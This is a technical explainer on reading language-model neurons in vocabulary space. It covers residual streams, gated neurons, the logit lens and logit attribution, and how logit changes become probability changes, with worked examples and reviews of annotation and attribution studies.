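# Reading neurons in vocabulary space: how a language model's last layers shape next-token probabilities

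## How a neuron's output becomes a next-token probability

Large language models produce text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. Part of the computation takes place in small units called neurons, and a model has from tens of thousands to more than a million of them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's running state, in an amount that depends on the text so far. The model turns that state into its prediction with a single matrix, so anyone with the weights can multiply a neuron's vector by the matrix and get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens often form a recognizable group, such as words for drinks or relative pronouns. Researchers call the list of scores a vocabulary projection and use it to interpret neurons without running the model on any text.

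Reading a neuron as a list of tokens takes little computation, but the result is easy to overinterpret. How much the list shows about the model's actual output depends on the neuron's layer, the strength and sign of its activation, and what happens to its vector before the prediction.

### From text to a probability

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token position, a model keeps a vector that starts as a learned embedding of the token. Each layer then adds to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the view of the vector as a "residual stream".

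Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier positions into the current one, and the feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write one layer as two additions:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Both steps add to the vector rather than overwrite it. A block can cancel an earlier block's contribution only by adding its negative, and the final state is the embedding plus everything the blocks added. The survey omits normalization from these equations, as interpretability papers often do. Real models also rescale the vector at several points, and the rescaling that matters most here comes at the end.

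After the last layer, the final normalization brings the vector to a standard size. One common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; another, RMSNorm, divides by their root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix U has one row per vocabulary token, and the dot product of a token's row with the normalized vector is that token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

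logits = U · norm(x)

p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If some component adds 1 to the second logit, the probabilities become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first and third tokens lose probability although their logits stay the same. Adding 1 to all three logits would change nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

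Because the final state is a sum, a token's logit is also a sum. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits the logit into one term for each attention block, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding. Each term is the dot product of that component's output with the token's unembedding vector. This decomposition ignores the final normalization. The feed-forward terms split further into contributions from individual neurons.

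### Neurons in a plain feed-forward layer

In the original transformer, the feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix (Shazeer, 2020, *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*). The nonlinear function was originally ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a similar but smooth function.

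Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, rewrite the same computation neuron by neuron. Leaving out bias terms, and with n neurons in the layer:

feedforward(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, f is the nonlinear function, aᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ is its output vector (Geva and colleagues call it a "value vector"). Training fixes kᵢ and vᵢ, so only the activation changes from one token to the next. A neuron can add more or less of its output vector but never a different one. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all, and for every token the model adds up all their output vectors, weighted by activation. Geva and colleagues note that only a few of the weights in this sum are large at any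 one time.

A ReLU activation cannot be negative, and a GELU activation never falls below about −0.17. So a neuron in a plain layer effectively pushes in only one direction. When it is strongly active, its output vector raises the logits of the tokens at the top of its vocabulary projection relative to those at the bottom.

### Gated neurons can push either way

Few current models have plain layers. Shazeer tried a family of replacements in which a second set of input weights acts as a gate, and one of them, SwiGLU, has become a standard component: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have it. Google's Gemma models have a close variant, GeGLU. The sum over neurons keeps its form, and what changes is the activation:

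aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (kᵢ · x)

The vector gᵢ holds the gate weights. Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. SwiGLU uses three matrices and the plain layer uses two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The average negative log-probability on held-out text still fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. He offered no explanation for the gain.

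The second factor, kᵢ · x, can be negative. Suppose the gate product gᵢ · x is 3, so that Swish gives about 2.86. The activation is then about 11.4 if kᵢ · x is 4, and about −11.4 if it is −4. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, conclude that the same neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, depending on context. This matters for reading neurons because subtracting the vector demotes the tokens at the top of the neuron's token list and promotes those at the bottom.

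*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that a gated neuron's large activations fall into a positive and a negative group, and that the two are roughly equally common. Because of this pattern, the paper counts each neuron as two features, one per sign. However, the distribution it plots is for a single neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, so the split may not be even for every neuron.

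One of their examples, neuron 7312 in layer 41 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, shows the asymmetry. Its highest-scoring tokens include "apologize", "apology" and "apologies", while its lowest-scoring tokens include "Pension" and fragments such as "érm". In a sentence where someone apologizes for taking a month, the neuron reaches an activation of 23 on the word "apologies", and its output vector points toward words of apology. At a strongly negative activation, it would point away from those words and toward the fragments, which is hard to describe as promoting anything.

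Gerstner and Schütze also point out a symmetry that makes output vectors even harder to interpret on their own. If the signs of a gated neuron's input weights kᵢ and output vector vᵢ are both flipped, the two changes cancel and the neuron behaves as before, but its token list is reversed. Finding out which end of the list the neuron promotes therefore requires checking the sign of its activation on real text. A smaller complication is that Swish dips slightly below zero (to about −0.28) for mildly negative inputs, which flips the sign again. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this dip cannot be ignored.

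Model families also differ in neuron count and normalization. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total, and Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million. Gemma 3 also has an extra normalization step, which Shabalin and Piotrowski call unusual, that it applies to the feed-forward output before adding it to the residual stream. This step rescales the neuron's vector, and a vocabulary projection has to take the rescaling into account.

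### The logit lens

The idea of reading internal vectors as tokens became popular through a technique for whole states. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits it to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who introduced it in a 2020 blog post under the name "logit lens". The recipe is short: take the residual stream after some intermediate layer, skip all remaining layers, and apply the final normalization and the unembedding matrix straight away. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) sets the two computations side by side:

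model's logits = U · norm(x + everything the later layers add)

logit lens = U · norm(x)

The result is the prediction that the model would make if the later layers added nothing.

nostalgebraist worked mainly with the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per position. In this model the unembedding matrix is the same matrix that embeds the input tokens. The main test text was a passage from the abstract of the paper that announced GPT-3. For each position and layer, nostalgebraist plotted the top-ranked token, the rank that the layer gave to the model's eventual first choice, and the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the layer's distribution and the final one.

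The intermediate distributions made sense surprisingly often. The earliest layers sometimes produced nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. By the middle of the network, the top prediction was usually a fair guess, and later layers reordered the leading candidates. After "model with 175", an intermediate layer ranked "million" first and the final layer ranked a comma first, but the correct continuation was "billion". After "an aut", the top prediction changed from "oreceptor" to the correct "oregressive". Some predictions emerged late. For example, when a sentence about the word "plasma" repeated its own phrasing, "plasma" was the obvious next token but ranked first only in the last few layers.

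The readings almost never looked like the input token, even after the first layer, but a good part of the input apparently survives in a form that can't be seen in a list of top tokens. nostalgebraist at first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input immediately and moves on to predictions. Readers then pointed out that KL divergence is not symmetric and suggested measuring it in the other direction as well. That measurement still showed a jump after the first layer, but a much smaller one, and input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000.

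The evidence for this is plots for a handful of passages, without a rate measured over a large sample, and the architecture doesn't guarantee it. As nostalgebraist observed, a model could compute exactly the same function as GPT-2 but rotate its internal vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return gibberish. The proposed explanation for why GPT-2 doesn't do this is that each layer adds to its input, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout, and that the usual penalty on large weights in training favors many small changes over a few big ones. This is plausible, but it only describes tendencies, and a follow-up in 2021 found that some other models needed a modified decoder before their readings became clear. Later variants correct for the skipped layers. The tuned lens, as *MicroLens* (2026) summarizes it, learns a separate linear map with an offset for each layer.

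### From a whole state to one neuron

A logit lens reading blends everything that the model has added up to that point. To find out what one component contributes, researchers use the additive structure again. If o is the output of a feed-forward block and normalization is left aside, then

U · (x + o) = U · x + U · o

and the second term is the block's own contribution to the logits. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this step, under the name direct logit attribution, as an extension of the logit lens to single components.

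Geva and colleagues found that whole feed-forward outputs are hard to interpret from their top tokens. Annotators looked for concepts shared among the top tokens of these outputs in GPT-2. Excluding groups made up only of function words or punctuation, they could assign 11.8% of the tokens to a shared concept, compared with 16% for randomly generated vectors and 36.7% for the output vectors of single neurons. Summing over thousands of neurons evidently obscures shared concepts, so examining neurons individually can reveal concepts that are hard to see in the whole output.

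For a single neuron, the projection U · vᵢ gives a list of token scores, which is fixed because vᵢ is fixed. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) interpret the highest-scoring tokens as those the neuron promotes and the lowest-scoring as those it suppresses. They add that most neurons mix several concepts. The neuron's activation multiplies every score by the same number, which can be negative for a gated neuron.

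This list describes a neuron's effect on the logits, and it isn't computed from any particular text. The logit lens instead turns the complete state at one position in one text into a provisional prediction, so the list should not be read like a logit lens result. If "coffee" is at the top of a neuron's list, a positive activation raises the logit of "coffee", though perhaps by too little to matter against everything else in the sum. The list also doesn't show which texts activate the neuron.

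For a neuron in the final layer, only the final normalization comes between the output vector and its projection to logits, so the token list is close to the neuron's real effect. A neuron in an earlier layer also changes the input to later layers, which may amplify, cancel or transform its effect. The final layer contains one in twelve of the neurons in the smallest GPT-2 and one in thirty-two of those in Llama 3.1 8B.

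## Calculating a neuron's effect on each token

A neuron's token list ranks the vocabulary, but the ranking alone does not show how much the neuron changes each token's probability. This also depends on the neuron's activation, the scale of the residual stream, and how probable the token would be without the neuron. For a neuron in the final layer, a single run of the model gives all three values.

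### From an output vector to changes in logits

The final normalization divides the residual stream by a scale s, which differs from position to position and has to come from an actual run. The normalization's learned weights stay fixed after training, so one can multiply them into the unembedding matrix in advance. The calculation has five steps:

1. Multiply each column of the unembedding matrix U by the matching normalization weight. Call the result M. It still has one row per token.
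2. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract from each row of M the average of that row. LayerNorm removes the mean of the residual stream's entries, and centering the rows of M has the same effect. Models with RMSNorm skip this step.
3. Multiply M by the neuron's output vector v to get one fixed score per token.
4. Multiply the scores by the neuron's activation a, or by the difference between a and a baseline a₀.
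5. Divide by s.

The result is the change in token w's logit:

d_w = (a − a₀) × (M_w · v) / s

Here M_w is the row of M for token w. Suppose that a neuron's scores for four tokens are 0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, that its activation is 6 and that the scale is 3. With a baseline of zero, the logits change by 0, +1, 0 and −1. (LayerNorm usually also adds a learned offset at the end. The offset gives each token a constant that no neuron affects, so it drops out of d_w.)

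The first three steps need only the weights, so one can run them for every neuron before choosing a text. They also determine the ranking of tokens when the activation is positive, since s is the same positive number for every token. The normalization weights differ from entry to entry, so leaving them out can change which tokens come first. Geva and colleagues omit the normalization from their derivation but report checking separately that their findings hold with it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) handles the neuron's input in the same way, multiplying the normalization weights into the input weights and dividing by the scale observed in the run. For Gemma 3's extra normalization of the feed-forward output, one also multiplies v by that normalization's weights before step 3 and divides by its scale as well as s.

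The choice of baseline, a₀, depends on the question. Setting a₀ to zero gives the effect of everything the neuron adds. Setting it to the neuron's average activation on ordinary text shows how much the effect differs from usual. If the neuron in the example averages 4, an activation of 6 is only 2 above that, so the changes are a third as large as with a baseline of zero. Zhang and colleagues list zero and the average as the usual replacement values for ablation. For "patching", they take the activation from a contrasting input.

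### From changes in logits to changes in probabilities

Let l_w be the logit of token w before the change and p_w its probability. After the change, the softmax gives

p′_w = exp(l_w + d_w) / sum over j of exp(l_j + d_j)

Dividing the top and bottom by the old denominator, the sum of exp(l_j), turns the old logits into the old probabilities:

p′_w = p_w exp(d_w) / sum over j of p_j exp(d_j)

So each token's probability first grows or shrinks by the factor exp(d_w), and then a common division brings the total back to 1. With the changes from the example and starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the calculation runs like this:

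| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | p × exp(d) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.337 |
| B | 0.30 | +1 | 0.815 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.15 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.101 |
| D | 0.05 | −1 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 1.484 | 1.000 |

Token B overtakes token A, which loses about a third of its probability although its logit stays the same. If the neuron is gated and its activation is −6 instead of 6, the logit changes switch sign and the probabilities become 0.558, 0.123, 0.167 and 0.152. To remove a neuron's contribution from a prediction, one applies the same formula to the model's actual output with the sign of every d_w flipped.

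Adding a constant c to every d_w multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c), so the constant cancels. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with four tokens that have logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and therefore probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits changes the probabilities to 0.20, 0.07, 0.20 and 0.53, and adding 6, 4, 4 and 4 instead gives the same result. In the second case, the last three tokens all become less likely even though each of their logits rises by 4.

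A token gains probability exactly when exp(d_w) is larger than the average of exp(d_j) over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities before the change. The token with the largest d_w therefore always gains and the one with the smallest always loses, unless all the changes are equal. For the tokens in between, the outcome depends on which other tokens are likely in that text, so the sign of d_w alone doesn't determine it. Geva and colleagues wrote that a positive score increases a token's probability and a negative score decreases it, but they treated the softmax denominator as a constant. The denominator is the same for every token, but it changes when the neuron's contribution is added.

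For small changes there is a simpler form. Taking logarithms of the formula for p′_w gives

log p′_w − log p_w = d_w − log(sum over j of p_j exp(d_j)) ≈ d_w − average of d under p

In the example, the average of d under p is 0.30 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.25, so the approximation predicts that B's log-probability rises by 0.75. It actually rises by 0.605. The approximation leaves out half the variance of d under p, which accounts for most of the error. The error shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller. With changes of +0.1 and −0.1, the approximation gives 0.075 and the exact answer is 0.0736.

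The corresponding approximation for the probability itself is

p′_w − p_w ≈ p_w × (d_w − average of d under p)

Because of the factor p_w, the probability of the token at the top of a neuron's list may barely change. If that probability is one in 100,000 and the other logits stay the same, adding 1 to the token's logit raises it to about 2.7 in 100,000. A much smaller logit change for a leading candidate can change the text that the model produces.

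### Why the final layer is special

The feed-forward block of the final layer is the last block in the model, so no later block uses its neurons' outputs. The neurons run in parallel and do not use one another's outputs either. The last attention block has already run, so a final-layer neuron at one position can affect predictions at other positions only through the token the model chooses. The neuron's direct effect therefore differs from its total effect only because of the final normalization.

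This last difference comes down to a single number. If a change in the neuron's activation alters the scale from s to s′, then, leaving aside LayerNorm's constant offset,

new logits = (s / s′) × (old logits + d)

The direct effect, with the scale held fixed, is d. The total effect also includes the factor s/s′, which stretches or compresses all logits together. If the neuron's contribution is 5% as long as the residual stream and perpendicular to it, the scale grows by only about 0.1%. If a contribution of the same length points in the same direction as the residual stream, the scale grows by 5%. This second contribution would widen a gap of 10 between two logits to 10.5 if the scale were fixed, but the larger scale brings the gap back to 10, so the total effect is zero. Holding the scale fixed is therefore a good approximation for small contributions that are nearly perpendicular to the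 residual stream, but some final-layer neurons act mostly through the scale.

Anyone who has saved the final residual stream can also calculate s′, because the neuron's contribution is known exactly. One saved vector per position is enough to calculate the exact effect of removing any neuron or group of neurons in the last layer, without rerunning the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that measuring interventions generally requires a separate run of the model for each component.

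A neuron in an earlier layer can affect the output in many more ways, because every later block can respond to its contribution and to the responses of the blocks in between. A neuron in the next-to-last layer has four routes to the logits: straight through the residual stream, through the last attention block, through the last feed-forward block, or through both. Each further block doubles the number, so a neuron in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, which has 22 blocks after it, has about 4.2 million routes, not counting the different token positions that attention can connect. The formula for d_w covers only the direct route through the residual stream. Jantsch and colleagues make this objection to direct logit attribution in general and conclude that it is less informative in early layers.

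### Choosing a target

The calculation so far gives one number per token. Researchers looking for the neurons behind a particular prediction need one number per neuron, so they have to choose what to measure. Zhang and colleagues mention the logit of a token, the margin (usually a difference between two logits) and the loss, which in next-token prediction is the negative log-probability of the correct token.

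The simplest way to measure a neuron's effect on a token is by its contribution to that token's logit. These contributions add up across neurons, and they don't shrink when the model is already confident, as effects on probability do. However, a neuron that adds 1 to every logit would score 1 for every token without changing any probabilities, and a neuron that helps the correct token only by lowering other tokens' logits would score 0 for the correct token.

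Taking the difference between two logits cancels the constant. The difference d_B − d_A is also exactly the change in the log odds of B against A. In the four-token example, these odds rise from 0.6 to 1.63, a factor of e. The drawback is that the result depends on which token we choose to compare against. The neuron's effect on B is +1 relative to A but +2 relative to D. Such a comparison makes most sense when the task supplies the alternative, for example when a sentence mentions two people and the task is to predict which name comes next.

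A token's log-probability takes every other token's logit into account, but the effects of separate neurons on it are not additive. Adding a second neuron with the same output vector and activation as the one in the example would raise B's log-probability by only 0.339, compared with 0.605 for the first. Log-probability also changes very little when the token's probability is already close to 1. Raising a token's logit by 1 raises its log-probability by about 0.98 if the token starts at 1%, but by only 0.006 if it starts at 99%.

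Jantsch and colleagues chose the logit partly because of this saturation. Their method works backwards from a target token through the whole network, and gradients through the softmax vanish when the model is very confident. They note, however, that the logit misses gains in probability that come from suppressing competing tokens. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, they kept only the components their method ranked highest. The probability of the correct name rose to more than 140% of its normal level, then fell as they put back components that work against the correct answer. They attribute the fall partly to the logit target and partly to approximation errors.

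Yu and Ananiadou designed their score around log-probability:

score = log p(w | x + a·v) − log p(w | x)

The vector x is the residual stream just before the feed-forward block. Each term is a logit-lens reading, although the equations omit the final normalization. In an early layer, the score therefore describes a change in a provisional prediction rather than in the model's output. Even in the final layer, x lacks the contributions of the layer's other neurons, so the score can differ from the neuron's effect on the final prediction.

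Yu and Ananiadou tested the score against seven alternatives on factual sentences whose missing word was a language, capital, country, color, number or month. They used 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for Llama 7B. For each sentence, they used each rule to pick ten feed-forward neurons, set those neurons' weights to zero, and ran the model again. Removing the neurons picked by a good rule should make the correct token much less likely.

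| Rule for picking ten neurons | Probability of correct token, GPT-2 large | Probability of correct token, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's contribution alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Size of activation divided by the token's rank in the list | 4.0% | 13.0% |
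| Token's rank in the list | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of activation times length of the output vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Yu and Ananiadou's score came first in both models, but the next two rules were close behind, especially in GPT-2 large. The gap was larger between rules that consider the correct token and rules that don't. Removing the most active neurons even made the correct token slightly more likely, and Yu and Ananiadou suggest that strongly active neurons may be promoting competing tokens. A token's rank worked much better combined with the activation than alone, as the formula for d_w would suggest. The comparison used only sentences where the correct token already ranked among the model's top ten, so it covers facts that the models more or less knew.

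The choice of target also affects which layers appear to matter. In Llama 7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the rule based on increases in probability selected neurons from layers 23 to 31, while the rule based on log-probability selected them from layers 17 to 31. To find out why, Yu and Ananiadou moved from the input embedding to the final state in 60 equal steps and measured the correct token's probability at each step. The log-probability rose roughly linearly over the first 40 steps, and the probability rose roughly linearly over the last 20.

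The difference arises because the small-change formula for probability contains the factor p_w, which the formula for log-probability lacks. This factor is tiny until the model is close to its answer, so measuring importance by probability will tend to favor the last layers, even if earlier neurons change log-probability just as much.

A high log-probability score also doesn't guarantee that the answer appears among a neuron's top tokens. In *ACE*, a paper on editing facts in language models, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied Yu and Ananiadou's score to Qwen3-8B with the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". One neuron in layer 29 scored 1.15, and its top tokens include "basketball" and "baskets". A neuron in layer 27 scored 0.47, but "fire", "licer" and "phu" top its token list. This neuron may raise "basketball", with that token further down the list, or it may lower the strongest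 competing tokens, but we can't tell which from the top tokens.

### Contributions and removals

After a forward pass, the final normalization's scale s is known, so a token's logit can be split exactly into contributions. Each contribution is divided by s, and the results, plus any constant offset, sum to the logit. This holds for neurons in every layer. But the split describes only that run and doesn't predict what the model would do if someone removed a neuron and everything computed after it changed as a result.

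Removing a neuron can change a logit by much more than the neuron's own contribution in the additive account. Ignoring normalization, suppose that an early neuron contributes 0.5 to the logit of "Paris", a later neuron contributes 2, and everything else contributes 1, for a total of 3.5. The later neuron has an activation of 2, of which 1.5 comes from the early neuron's output vector, and it adds 1 to the logit per unit of activation. Removing the early neuron takes away its own 0.5 and also reduces the later neuron's contribution to 0.5. The logit falls by 2 to 1.5, which is four times the early neuron's contribution in the additive account. With different weights, the later neuron could instead offset the loss. If both neurons were in the final layer, neither would affect the other's activation, and the additive account would give the correct loss apart from the change in normalization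 scale.

Additive accounts can also contain large positive and negative scores that cancel. For the sentences about languages, Yu and Ananiadou added up the scores of all feed-forward neurons in Llama 7B and got 2.5. The positive scores alone added up to 77.4, so the negative ones must have added up to about −75. The top 100 neurons together scored 6.4, more than twice the total, which makes it hard to interpret any neuron's score as a share of the prediction. Scoring whole feed-forward layers instead of single neurons gave 1.74 for the same sentences. The two totals would be equal if the score were truly additive. They were closer for the sentences about months, at 2.8 and 3.05.

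Predicting the effect of removing a neuron requires changing its activation and recomputing what follows. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) does a version of this by raising one neuron's activation gradually from zero to its actual value and adding up the gradient of the correct answer's probability along the way. Since only one number varies, the full integral equals the answer's probability at the actual activation minus its probability at zero. This is the total effect of setting the neuron to zero, with the sign reversed, including every route through later layers. A single gradient at the actual activation takes less computation but gives a linear estimate. For a final-layer neuron with the scale held fixed, multiplying the gradient of log p_w by the activation gives the small-change form, d_w minus the average of d under p.

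The paper by Yang and colleagues does not clearly distinguish the two kinds of claim. Its appendix states a theorem of "strict linearity", according to which each feed-forward neuron's contribution to a logit is "strictly additive and independent of other neurons". The proof splits the logit in the usual way, into a base logit plus one term per neuron. The paper then extends the result to "any set of active neurons" and concludes that neurons do not interact in the logits.

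Without normalization, the sum correctly describes a finished run, but it fails when used to compare different sets of neurons. The activations in the sum depend on the state that earlier neurons helped to produce, and so do the attention outputs, which the proof treats as a fixed part of the base logit. Removing a neuron can therefore change both the base logit and the terms for later neurons.

The paper's own experiment on GPT-J, an older open model with 28 layers, supports this. Yang and colleagues removed the 100 top-ranked "query neurons", which help activate later neurons, from layers 16 and 18. The number of active "value neurons", which contribute directly to the answer, fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18, and from 33 to 7 in layer 19. The total fell from 77 to 17, although the theorem, if read as a claim about removal, implies that these neurons would not change.

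The second reason applies even in the final layer. The proof multiplies the residual stream directly by the unembedding matrix, but GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, the two models in the paper, both normalize it first. Normalization divides every contribution by the same scale s, which depends on all of them. If removing one neuron lowers s from 3 to 2.9, another neuron's contribution of 1 becomes about 1.03, even though its activation hasn't changed. This interaction is often small, but the theorem excludes interactions of any size.

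Yang and colleagues then derive a first-order formula for log-probability, equivalent to d_w minus the average of d under p, and call it an approximation of the neuron's causal effect. That description is fair for small changes in the final layer when the scale is nearly constant. In earlier layers, the formula approximates only the direct part of the effect.

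## Naming what a neuron promotes from its top tokens

A vocabulary projection scores every token, but people usually describe a neuron with a short label, such as "promotes drinks" or "promotes relative pronouns". Choosing this label takes judgment. The reader has to decide whether to use the top or bottom of the ranked token list, how many tokens to look at, and how many of them must share a property, then check that the property wouldn't turn up that often by chance.

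### From a ranked list to a label

The sign of the activation determines which end of the list to read. Avrahamy and colleagues give the example of neuron 9005, a gated neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. Its activation is positive on technical text about negation and sign, such as a statement that x − y equals x + (−y), and their analysis of the output vector suggests that it promotes "negative" and "positive" there. On phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", the activation is negative and larger in magnitude, at −4.53, and the neuron appears to promote "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

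The problem can affect even GPT-2's plain neurons. Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative activations are sometimes among the ten largest contributors in a layer. Since GELU activations are never more than slightly negative, these neurons must have unusually long output vectors.

Under Geva and colleagues' labeling rule, an annotator searches a neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens for patterns that at least four of them share. The annotator then describes each pattern and marks it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). A neuron can have several patterns or none.

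They published one annotated list in full, for neuron 1090 in layer 6 of a model they call WikiLM. The annotator marked 24 of the 30 words as positions or directions, including "front", "rear", "aft" and "northbound". Three more ("Name", "surname" and "name") were labelled "naming", although the rule requires four words. "Etymology" was also on the list and could have been the fourth. The annotator left "hind" out of the positions group, perhaps because the definition next to it described a fish. The main label is still convincing, but the example shows how much the details depend on the annotator.

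People also find patterns in noise, so the rule needs a control. Geva and colleagues drew random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real output vectors, projected them onto the vocabulary, and had annotators look for concepts in the resulting top tokens too.

### The 2022 annotation study

The study covered the smallest GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, whose vocabulary is 267,744 whole words. Geva and colleagues sampled 10 neurons from each layer, 120 in GPT-2 and 160 in WikiLM, and graduate students in natural language processing labeled them. The table gives the share of the neurons' top 30 tokens that fitted some concept.

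| What they projected | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole feed-forward outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Whole feed-forward outputs, without function words and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

These are shares of tokens, not of neurons, so 37% means that about 11 of the 30 tokens fitted a concept on average, compared with about 5 for a random vector. The share ranged across layers from 20% to 65% in GPT-2 and from 40% to 70% in WikiLM. Neurons had an average of 1.1 concepts in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, while random vectors had about 0.5.

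In GPT-2, almost all of the advantage of real neurons over random vectors comes from semantic concepts. Annotators assigned 24.9% of the real neurons' tokens to semantic concepts, but only 4% of the random vectors' tokens. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves about 12% for syntactic concepts in both cases, so a syntactic label such as "plural nouns" is much weaker evidence than a semantic one such as "drinks". In WikiLM, annotators found no semantic or syntactic concepts in the random vectors, only groups of names, which make up a large part of that vocabulary.

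Geva and colleagues think their numbers underestimate how often neurons encode concepts. Labeling one neuron took 8.5 minutes on average, many tokens were rare words or fragments, and some patterns, such as European villages near rivers, required outside knowledge. Annotators probably did miss some patterns, but they also found meaningless ones in random vectors. The gap between real and random vectors, 21 percentage points in GPT-2 and 32 in WikiLM, is therefore a better guide to how often neurons encode concepts than the raw shares.

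To check the effect of leaving out normalization, Geva and colleagues also projected each GPT-2 output vector after applying LayerNorm to it. The top-30 lists with and without LayerNorm had an average overlap of 64.5%, measured as shared tokens divided by all distinct tokens in the two lists, or about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. This difference usually wouldn't change a broad label, but it might invalidate a claim about one particular token.

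The top tokens of whole feed-forward outputs sometimes fitted a concept, especially in GPT-2, where 46% did, but most of these concepts were just function words and punctuation. Small contributions from many neurons can add up to this result. Suppose 100 equally active neurons each add 3 to the scores of their own small group of words and 0.1 to the score of the comma. The comma gets 10 in total and each group's words get only 3, so the comma tops the list although no single neuron favors it much.

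In the models Geva and colleagues tested, a layer's ten largest contributions typically accounted for only about 5% of the summed lengths of all contributions. The last two layers of WikiLM seem to be an exception. Annotators could assign fewer than 4% of the tokens there to a concept, which Geva and colleagues attribute to a few neurons whose extreme contributions dominate the sum.

### Combining promoted tokens with activating texts

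Labeling all 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by hand would take about 65,000 hours at 8.5 minutes per neuron. Automated pipelines use another language model instead, usually by showing it the texts on which a neuron is most active and asking for a description. The resulting description covers what activates the neuron, which may differ from what the neuron promotes.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with two that start from the output. One projects the vector onto the vocabulary and gives the top and bottom 50 tokens to GPT-4o mini, which writes the description. The other fixes the activation at a high value on 32 random passages, reruns the model, and gives GPT-4o mini the tokens whose logits changed most on average. Rerunning the model captures the total effect, though at an activation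 that may be far from normal. The projection takes one matrix multiplication but captures only the direct effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the projection "correlative", which is fair for early layers but too weak a description for the final one.

They applied these methods to 2,560 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and to 9,600 features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector in the set is a feature.

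Each description faced two tests:

- **Input:** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron according to the description, and five neutral ones. The description passed if average activation was higher on the first five, so a meaningless description would pass about half the time.
- **Output:** The researchers generated text while amplifying the neuron, and again while amplifying each of two random ones. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. A guess would be right a third of the time.

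Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test, and the two output-based methods did better on the output test, often by wide margins, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources beat each alone on both tests, except on the input test for the Llama neurons, where a more elaborate method scored highest. That method writes several descriptions from activating texts and keeps the one that best predicts the activations.

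In one of their examples, a feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Either fact alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

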